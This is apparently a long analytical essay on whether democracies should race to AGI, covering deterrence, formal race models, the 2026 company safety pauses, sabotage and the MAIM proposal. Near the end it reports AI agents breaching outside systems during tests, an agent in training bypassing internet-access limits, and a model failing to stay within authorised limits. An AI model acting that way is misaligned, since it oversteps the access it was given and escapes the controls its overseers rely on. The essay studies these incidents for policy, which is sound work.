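Many wars also have limited aims, and better technology does not determine how much a country is willing to sacrifice for them. The United States had far better weapons than the Taliban, yet it withdrew from Afghanistan in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. Jon Lindsay, who teaches international affairs at Georgia Tech, thinks AI will not change this. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) describes war as "a costly bargaining process" in which machines can observe and shoot, but people still have to judge what is worth fighting for.

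Lindsay puts the chance of AGI in the next 15 years or so at about zero, so he is describing much weaker machines than supporters of racing have in mind. Robot armies could make a long occupation easier to sustain by sparing the occupier's soldiers. A war between the United States and China over national survival also might not have limited aims. The point about limited wars is therefore better evidence that the first to build AGI would not get its way everywhere than that it could not win the war it cared about most.

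### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

China and Russia could retaliate against an American attack with any nuclear weapons that survived it. To impose its will on them by force, the United States would have to find and destroy almost all their submarines and mobile launchers at once, and then intercept any missiles they still managed to fire. If even a few missiles got through, they could destroy several American cities.

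Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could neutralise a nuclear deterrent. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how AI might help find a submarine from its wake or from tiny changes in water temperature. But AI would also help the submarine hide. It could insert fake images into a satellite feed, or direct underwater drones that imitate a submarine's signature. According to the article, both sides would probably keep adapting, so any decisive lead would be brief and hard to recognise at the time. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon also argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

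Countermeasures take time, however, and *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) doubts that there would be enough. It gives the example of America's Columbia-class submarines. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. If AI greatly accelerated science, a rival might find weaknesses faster than anyone could modify the submarines.

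The same delays affect the attacker, who would need to build and deploy new sensors, missiles and defences on a large scale, and to trust them without a realistic test. A lead of months looks far too short for that unless AI accelerates manufacturing as much as research. But such a lead would still frighten a rival, because the rival cannot be sure what the leader has found.

### The American nuclear monopoly

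A democracy was once the only country with a revolutionary weapon. The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For those four years, several times longer than the present lead in AI, the Soviet Union could not have answered a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons of its own.

According to Dialogue Review, the United States could in theory have used those years to make itself an unchallengeable world government. Americans seriously discussed building up the arsenal and then threatening a nuclear first strike, but did not do it. The early arsenal was small, and bombers would have had to get past Soviet air defences, so it is doubtful that an attack in the first years would have succeeded. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online forum discussion, suggests that killing millions of people outside self-defence would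 also have been politically unacceptable. Whether an advantage is decisive therefore depends partly on what its holder is willing to do.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons brought influence, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948 or from building its own bomb with the help of spies inside the American programme. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) argues that the arms race that followed brought the United States closer to destruction than ever before. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even.

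Supporters of racing can take some comfort from this history, because a democracy was alone in having the atomic bomb and did not use it to conquer the world. But this restraint also allowed the monopoly to end. To keep it, the United States would have had to stop the Soviet programme, probably by war. If a democracy led in AI and its rivals kept working, it would also have to choose between stopping them and letting them catch up, unless it advanced too fast for them to follow.

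The most important difference between AI and the atomic bomb is that a capable AI may help to build its successor. AI might also disable an enemy's weapons without killing millions, which would remove much of the moral objection that restrained the Americans. It could therefore give its owner a more durable and more usable advantage than the bomb did.

Other differences make an AI monopoly harder to hold. The Manhattan Project worked in isolation under government control, while private companies build AI and some of them publish their models. The bomb's power was obvious after Hiroshima, but AI may take years to spread through an economy. AI's owners also have to align it, a problem the bomb's owners never faced because a bomb has no goals of its own.

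A country might not know when it had won the race. In 1949, paper filters on American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test, but some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the result. The Modern War Institute expects no comparable way to detect superintelligence. The leading country could miss its opportunity to use its lead, and a rival could panic over a breakthrough that had not happened.

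### A contest without a finish line

Anthropic describes a continuing contest and does not claim that democracies can win it outright. Its 2028 paper warns that the word "race" gives "the false impression that there is a finish line". The contest has four fronts: building the most capable models, using them at home, spreading them abroad, and keeping society stable as the economy changes. Anthropic considers the first most important.

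This is hard to reconcile with other parts of the paper, which call 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" and express a hope to "lock in" a larger lead. A temporary lead can still be valuable, but the paper's urgency comes from the suggestion that a country that misses this opportunity may not get another.

Even if there is no finish line, democracies have good reasons to stay at or near the front. They could find flaws in their own software before an enemy did, keep their armed forces strong enough to deter an attack, and have something to offer in negotiations. Bauschard accepts these reasons but rejects the idea of a race. The benefits grow or shrink with the lead, so a country that slowed down for three months to fix a safety problem would lose only some of them temporarily. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that losing is much less bad if the losers can catch up.

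If domination requires a very large lead, as they argue, a democracy can tolerate being a little behind but not far behind. That is a reason to keep up with China and to spend on security and adoption as well as on the next model, but a much weaker reason to accept serious risks in order to finish a few months earlier.

An endless contest would also weaken part of the case for a long lead. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. If that never becomes clear, the leader has to make time for safety and negotiate agreements while its rivals are still close behind.

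## Does competition make AI development less safe?

In October 2024 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied to Amodei's entente strategy in an essay called *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that if nobody knows how to control superintelligence, whoever builds it first will lose control of it and end up no better off than everyone else, however large the democracies' lead. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race", unlike an ordinary arms race, in which the winner at least comes out ahead of the loser.

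Tegmark argues that an American rush to build AGI would set off a Chinese one, and that both countries would cut corners on safety. He thinks the world is closer to building AGI than to learning how to control it. He complains that most alignment work trains language models not to say harmful things, without giving them harmless goals. He also expects the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, software tools and other programs, and researchers know even less about aligning such a combination.

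Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that a superintelligence could escape human control. They are more hopeful than Tegmark that developers can learn to prevent this in time, and nobody can yet settle who is right. The Hugging Face attack, almost two years after the essay, showed that people could lose control of agents much weaker than a superintelligence. That supports Tegmark's view that control lags behind capability, but it doesn't show that the problem can't be solved.

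### Tool AI and its critics

Tegmark's alternative is tool AI, which he defines as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. His examples include medical research, self-driving cars and personalised teaching. Governments would let companies sell any AI tool that met national safety standards, as they already do with medicines and aircraft. Developers would have to prove quantitatively that their products were safe. Tegmark notes that jet engines have a failure rate below 0.0001 per cent per hour, and that the risk of a meltdown at a nuclear reactor is below 0.0001 per cent per year. Nobody could develop or sell AGI without offering a similar guarantee.

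Neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party wants a company to build something that could overthrow it, so Tegmark expects each to ban uncontrollable AGI at home, even without a treaty. The two would then have a shared reason to press other countries to do the same.

Some readers objected that Tegmark's definition of tool AI takes for granted that people can control it. It is easy to show that people can control a program that only predicts protein shapes, but much harder to show this for a general assistant that manages someone's daily work, which is what many customers want. If tool AI includes such assistants, somebody still has to work out how to control them; if it doesn't, Tegmark is asking companies to give up much of what AI could do. Someone might also use a controllable assistant to help build one that people can't control.

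The ban would also get harder to enforce. Training a given model becomes cheaper as chips and algorithms improve, so rules that at first apply to large data centres might eventually have to cover home computers. A government could also apply the standards to commercial products while it pursued AGI in a secret military programme.

Other readers thought racing could be rational even for a country that took the danger seriously. Suppose its leaders are certain that a rival will build AGI, and think there is a 50 per cent chance of losing control of it no matter who builds it. Holding back would not spare them that risk, and if the AGI stayed under control, the rival would own it. But if the rival would hold back too, racing would create a danger that neither country had to face. The right choice depends on how likely the rival is to race, how bad its victory would be, and how much hurrying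 raises the chance of losing control.

Tegmark answers that leaders who understood the danger would refuse to build AGI whatever their rivals did. That may be true of leaders who think disaster is nearly certain, but those who think it merely possible, or who expect to study AGI safely in a laboratory, would still have a reason to want AGI first.

### A model of cutting corners

Competition could also be dangerous if developers can control AI, but only by taking precautions that slow them down. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this case. It works as follows:

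1. Each team has a certain capability, *c*, which it cannot change.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. Each team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.

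A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much worse the team considers a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with an *e* of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Someone who expects a Chinese victory to bring permanent dictatorship would put *e* close to 1.

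Now take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It would then have a chance of success of about *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*

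If *D* is less than *e*, the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win is *D*/*e*, and the chance of disaster at that level is 1 − *D*/*e*. If *D* is at least *e*, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

| Lead (*D*) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety (*D*/*e*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |

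Suppose a leader 0.25 ahead of a bitter enemy (*e* = 1) raised its safety to 0.5. The follower could then win with safety just under 0.25. It would prefer a nearly 25 per cent chance of success to a rival's victory, which is worth nothing to it. The leader has to keep its safety at 0.25 to stop the follower from trying.

Both sides of the debate over racing can cite this result. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want a longer lead so that the United States has time to work on safety, while their opponents want less enmity. Either change lowers the risk in the model, but only the ratio of the lead to the enmity matters. If a policy doubled the lead from 0.25 to 0.5 and also doubled the enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk would stay at 50 per cent. Export controls that widened the gap with China could therefore fail to improve safety if they increased the enmity enough.

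How long a company can delay for safety without losing its lead depends on how far behind its nearest competitor is. An American company may be months ahead of every Chinese laboratory, but if another American company is only weeks behind, the leader can delay only for weeks, unless the two agree to slow down together.

The model also assumes that a team can achieve total safety by giving up enough speed, which Tegmark doubts. Nobody can say how many months a lead of 0.25 represents. The model can help show which changes raise or lower the danger, but its percentages are not forecasts.

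### What rivals know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, talent and resources matter much more than cutting corners.

If no team knows any capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains *se*ε/µ, but it also adds ε/*n* to its risk of causing a disaster. The two balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), or at total safety if that figure exceeds 1. The paper's formulas for all three cases give the following chances of disaster:

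| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, development is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take more risk. When µ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own, as in the last row.

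Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams but only about 1.3 per cent for five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

### What later models changed

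In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added some. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, then

P(A wins) = exp(*mk*<sub>A</sub>) ÷ [exp(*mk*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*mk*<sub>B</sub>)]

The number *m* is how decisive the race is. If state A is ahead by 0.25, it wins 56 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, and more than 99 per cent when *m* is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more.

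Adding luck also changes the result on information. Two states that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own, except in highly decisive races, where small differences in performance settle who wins. The 2013 warning against information therefore applies mainly to those races.

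An earlier model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, implies that a larger gap between two rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. In a milder rivalry, the state that is behind avoids a risky technology unless it catches up, but a state far behind a bitter enemy may feel it has little to lose by gambling. If the model is right, a long American lead would be safest when China does not see American dominance as a catastrophe.

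Rivals can also take risks because they overestimate each other. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the US government to delay the Manhattan Project for more calculations and tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that uncertainty about Germany's progress helps to explain why the government put development ahead of safety. Germany turned out to be much less dangerous than the government had feared, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one.

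In the 2013 and 2023 models, each side chooses its level of safety only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the danger is low, racing is the stable outcome. If it is high, the firms slow down out of self-interest. The leader stops at some distance ahead of safety research and waits until either that research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or restraint can be stable, and which one occurs depends a good deal on what each firm expects the other to do.

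On this account, even firms that care only about profit can be cautious despite competition, but only if they believe the danger is high and can see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models for a time, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a larger lead before anyone reacts.

Fudenberg and Koh study this further in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology. Both may keep going until disaster strikes if firms learn this slowly, or if each believes that its rival is probably the kind of firm that never stops. More transparency can hurt at first, because a firm that expects to learn quickly when its rival stops may prefer to wait for that rather than stop first.

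Transparency has a different effect here than in the 2013 model because firms can respond to what they see. A firm is tempted to cut corners when it knows a rival is close, but it can stop if it knows the rival has stopped. Information about firms' decisions may therefore be more useful for safety than information about their capabilities.

### How much danger competition could add

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the effect. He models three companies during the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Faster research brings a company closer to a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three, and each company counts only its own share of that risk.

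In the model, time makes AI development safer because researchers keep learning about safety. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 per cent. Slowing down also means spending more months with dangerous AI systems, but in the main version of the model, the extra safety knowledge outweighs the added risk.

| | Racing | Common rule on research speed |
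|---|---|---|
| Length of the period | 18 months | 69 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 4.1% |

Making every company devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, instead of 5 per cent, lowers the risk only to 53.6 per cent if they keep racing. This result depends partly on the assumption that half of normal safety learning needs time but no dedicated computing power. If safety research depended more on computing power, the larger share would presumably reduce the risk more.

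Competition for the prize accounts for only part of the extra danger, because a company that ignored the risk it imposed on others would also go too fast. Gan averages two ways of separating the causes and attributes 65 per cent of the extra danger to competition if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, or 44 per cent if that chance is 25 per cent.

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that companies in the model would race at the speed he assumed. The model therefore illustrates how much harm competition could do if those inputs are right, but it cannot show that competition is why real companies go as fast as they do. If the period is shorter than about 13 months or the danger at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, no strength of contest makes the companies in the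 model race at the assumed speed.

Gan finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. He makes a similar criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord includes safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so each company still gains as much from hurrying as it did before.

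### How people behave in a simulated race

A central assumption for Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is that racing means giving up some safety for an advantage. This makes racing dangerous partly by definition, and it leaves open how much safety people give up under pressure.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this with 338 participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They built on race models such as *To regulate or not* (2019), in which developers who ignore safety move faster and bear the risk themselves. Players competed in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. After the first five rounds, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

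Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would behave more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that a player's general attitude to risk would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction.

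When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that players were substantially more likely to make an unsafe choice just after their opponent had made one. Players were also less likely to make an unsafe choice when they were ahead, but the evidence for this is thin because the effect only just reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and did not in another (*p* = 0.113). The paper's title therefore overstates its results, since the evidence about copying an opponent is much stronger than the evidence about falling behind.

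The researchers found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on them. A setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who took the risk. In a real AI disaster, most of the victims would be other people, which might make a developer either more careful or less careful.

### What AI companies did in 2026

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, and companies have less reason to prevent harms that fall on outsiders, take a long time to appear or are hard to trace. Rendall and colleagues add that a race between countries would draw time and resources away from safety research and make it much harder for the United States and China to work on safety together. Such a race would probably also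 encourage secrecy, which would hinder public debate about the risks.

Some company heads say they would like to escape this pressure. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve.

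A month later, Anthropic weakened its own promise to pause. It had pledged to halt development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February, it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor (2026) reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and Transformer covered it in *The end of voluntary pauses*.

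The new condition closely resembles the leader's behaviour in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a team takes only the precautions its lead allows. It is the clearest sign in 2026 that competition weakened a safety commitment, and it came from Anthropic, which ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's safety index that summer. But the weaker pledge may not mean a change in conduct. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the old pledge when that became difficult, and the new one may be a more honest account of what it would have done.

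AI agents under test at both OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems without permission. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported Anthropic's cases in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The tests were misconfigured. A company in a hurry might make that mistake, but a company without rivals might make it too. The incidents show that safeguards were inadequate, but they don't show that competition was the reason.

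Both companies then stopped some of their work. Anthropic halted cybersecurity tests with outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning exercises for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It later delayed pre-training its next model by more than six weeks.

OpenAI's pauses were more extensive. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after declaring it the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of danger in cybersecurity. The public version refuses advanced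 hacking requests.

Later that month, an agent in training bypassed OpenAI's limits on internet access. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

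These decisions are evidence that competition does not always override caution. OpenAI gave up training time and delayed a product even though its rivals had no obligation to wait. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest example, because the company acted on its own tests before the public could use the model. The decisions fit the account in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which a company may slow down on its own once it believes the danger is high enough.

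The other pauses are less impressive because they came after something had gone wrong, and the summer ones lasted weeks, far less than the years of extra time in Gan's comparison. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. An agent that attacks another company can bring lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so pausing protected the business as well as the public.

Those incentives were unusually strong because the harm appeared quickly and was easy to trace to its source. A developer would have much less reason to stop if a model had a hidden fault that showed up only after release, or if it added only slightly to a risk that every company shares. Anthropic's February policy addresses the harder decision of whether to stop in such cases more directly than any of the pauses do, and it makes the company's restraint depend on how far behind its competitors are.

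## Could a race lead to sabotage or war?

A government that expects to lose a race to superintelligence could steal the leader's models, sabotage its data centres or go to war to stop it.

Political scientists explain part of this danger with the security dilemma, an idea most closely associated with Robert Jervis. When a state arms itself to be safe, its rivals cannot tell whether the weapons are for defence or attack, so they assume the worst and arm themselves too. Everyone may end up less safe, and a state that expects to fall behind may decide to attack while it still can. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, applies this idea to AI and includes conflicting views on what follows.

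One of the essays, by James Fearon, gives an example from nuclear strategy. American missile defences are meant to stop incoming missiles, but they could also help the United States attack Russia first and then intercept any missiles Russia had left. Russian worries about these defences seem to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop.

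AI makes it harder for rivals to judge each other's capabilities. Satellite images can reveal missile silos, but progress in AI is mostly hidden in data, code and private computing clusters. A coalition that follows Amodei's entente strategy creates a more direct problem, because it openly seeks military superiority. Chinese leaders would have reason to feel threatened even if they understood the strategy correctly. The coalition could promise never to attack, but nothing would bind its future governments to that promise.

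Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks that a faster race might be safer. She thinks the long period before AGI is the most dangerous time, because nobody knows how close anyone is. If states got through this period quickly and could follow one another's progress through published test results and the size of training runs, they would have fewer chances to miscalculate. AGI might then help leaders predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade. But Kreps assumes that states will be moderately open about their progress. She admits that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides may be at a disadvantage, and a race increases the temptation to hide.

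Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed itself is dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop the ideas and diplomacy that made nuclear deterrence fairly stable, whereas AI could change the strategic situation in weeks. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to one another and cause great damage before people can intervene. Kreps is right that uncertainty is dangerous, but this supports openness more than speed.

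### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. They adopt two assumptions from people who favour an American crash programme, without claiming that either is true:

- Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. For this to happen, capabilities would have to leap ahead faster than rivals could follow, and the system would have to overcome nuclear deterrence.
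- States act rationally to survive, and they understand what superintelligence would mean for them.

From China's perspective, if the United States builds AGI first, China's nuclear weapons may no longer protect it, and its survival will depend on American goodwill. China therefore has a reason to stop the American project, and it must act before the project succeeds, because afterwards it will be too weak. A shorter version of the argument, published in AI Frontiers, describes the choice as one between permanent subordination and military action.

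A full nuclear attack on the United States would be suicidal for China, but Chinese leaders might think they could get away with a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using hackers, conventional missiles or even a small nuclear weapon. They might expect Washington to hold back from all-out retaliation because it also wants to avoid a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman add that in one war game about a race to build very powerful AI, the players who were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

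They consider three ways in which the United States could avoid provoking an attack, and find a problem with each:

- Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race against them.
- It might keep the project secret. But the construction, the electricity use and the movements of leading researchers would be hard to hide.
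- Its rivals might think they could still win. But the race would then have to be so close that nobody had time for safety.

If Chinese spies can steal the research, China can keep up and the American project gains little. But security too tight for theft makes an attack more attractive, and concentrating the work at a few guarded sites would also make the project easier to destroy.

This shows why a rival might want to attack, but not how likely it is to. Until superintelligence exists, the United States can still retaliate with everything it has. Before attacking, Chinese leaders would have to be confident that the project was close to success, that a limited strike would set it back far enough, and that Washington would respond mildly. If they were wrong about Washington's response, they could bring about the destruction they were trying to avoid.

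Even without a war, losing control of AGI would be more dangerous if it gave its builder a decisive advantage, because a system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Safety research could also fail to keep up with a leap in capability large enough to leave rivals behind.

The third danger is to liberal democracy. The company, project leader or security agency that controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the police as over China. A crash programme would also give that power to a few people quickly and secretly, before voters could have any say.

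### How much trust would restraint need?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. Each would rather hold back if the other does, but would race if it expected the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Their example uses these payoffs for each state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
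| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

(The table in the paper itself swaps the 0 and the 2, which contradicts its text.)

If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. With these payoffs, holding back is better whenever *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so a state needs very little trust in its rival.

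If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, *p* would have to exceed 50 per cent. If it were worth more than 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

In another example from the paper, American leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not. They regard both outcomes as equally bad, so they race, even though they think China will probably hold back. This example leaves out the risks of war and of damage to democracy, and assumes that a controlled American superintelligence is no worse than having none. The case for restraint therefore depends on leaders taking those two risks seriously.

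### What if the assumptions are wrong?

If superintelligence does not bring a decisive advantage, there is no trap. Military gains would come gradually, rivals would build their own systems, and nobody would need to risk a war to stop the leader. There would also be much less reason to race. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States could still pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

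Fearon thinks this case is more likely, because he doubts that AGI could overcome nuclear deterrence. But Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, points out in Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. This counts against racing, because China might attack if it believed AGI would give the United States a decisive advantage, even if AGI could not actually provide one. Americans who publicly predict total dominance make that belief more likely.

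Some evidence suggests that such beliefs affect decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought that AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. People may act differently in a real crisis, but it is a bad sign that these participants wanted to skip those procedures when a mistake could do the most harm.

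The assumption that states are rational and well informed could be wrong in two ways. First, leaders may not expect superintelligence to be decisive, and so have no reason to race or attack. This may be roughly true of China, whose government writes mostly about using AI in industry, though an American crash programme could change its mind. Second, leaders may understand the stakes but care more about prestige or conquest than safety. The trust dilemma would then not predict their behaviour well, because they might race even if they were sure their rival would hold back.

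### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Schmidt was formerly at Google, and Wang is now at Meta.

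The rivals would start with spying and covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run. If those failed, they could attack a data centre's power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that MAIM already describes the position the leading AI powers are in. A state that expects its rivals to wreck its project has little reason to spend a fortune on it. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, since China could see the site from space and would not wait for the project to succeed.

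The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate of the Cold War, but the two work differently. In nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, and an attack on a city is impossible to miss. Under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a project that has not yet harmed anyone, based on their judgment of what it will become. Because sabotage need not be suicidal, the threat of it is easier to believe than the threat of nuclear war, but states would also be more tempted to carry it out.

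MAIM requires rivals to know what is happening inside a data centre. The buildings are visible, but Brundage notes that companies can operate data centres in other countries, that chips can do many kinds of work, and that outsiders cannot see improvements in algorithms. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about monitoring because they expect a superintelligence project to need the very largest data centres, though they accept that more efficient algorithms or training spread across many sites could change this. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, perhaps with AI inspectors that protect commercial and military secrets. But if rivals could agree on inspections that intrusive, they might also agree on limits, and would have less need to threaten each other.

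Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think sabotage could slow progress in AI but not halt it permanently. A delay could still be useful if it kept one state from pulling far ahead. However, a state that expects sabotage will protect itself against it. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, a situation that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable.

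It is also unclear when a project would become threatening enough to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues are especially worried about AI that improves itself with little human involvement, and want states to distinguish such projects from acceptable ones. But companies are handing research over to AI gradually, so there may be no obvious point at which a project becomes unacceptable. Commercial models can be dangerous too. A Chinese general could see GPT-6 Astra, with its "Critical" rating for hacking, as a product, a weapon or a step towards dominance.

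The greatest danger is escalation. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states make clear in advance which responses they would use and in what order, and that they build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. These precautions are sensible, but a government whose territory has just been bombed may not believe that the attack is over. Covert sabotage is less provocative but harder to trace. Mueller points out that this weakens deterrence by retaliation, because a victim cannot credibly threaten an attacker it cannot identify. The victim might also blame the wrong country.

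In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The bombings show that states will treat data centres as targets, but because the conflict was already under way, they give little evidence about whether states would start a war to stop an AI project.

Some critics want to rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry harder to disrupt and developing defences against an enemy's AI-enabled forces. They aim to avoid a disaster whatever the outcome of the race, rather than to win it or slow it down.

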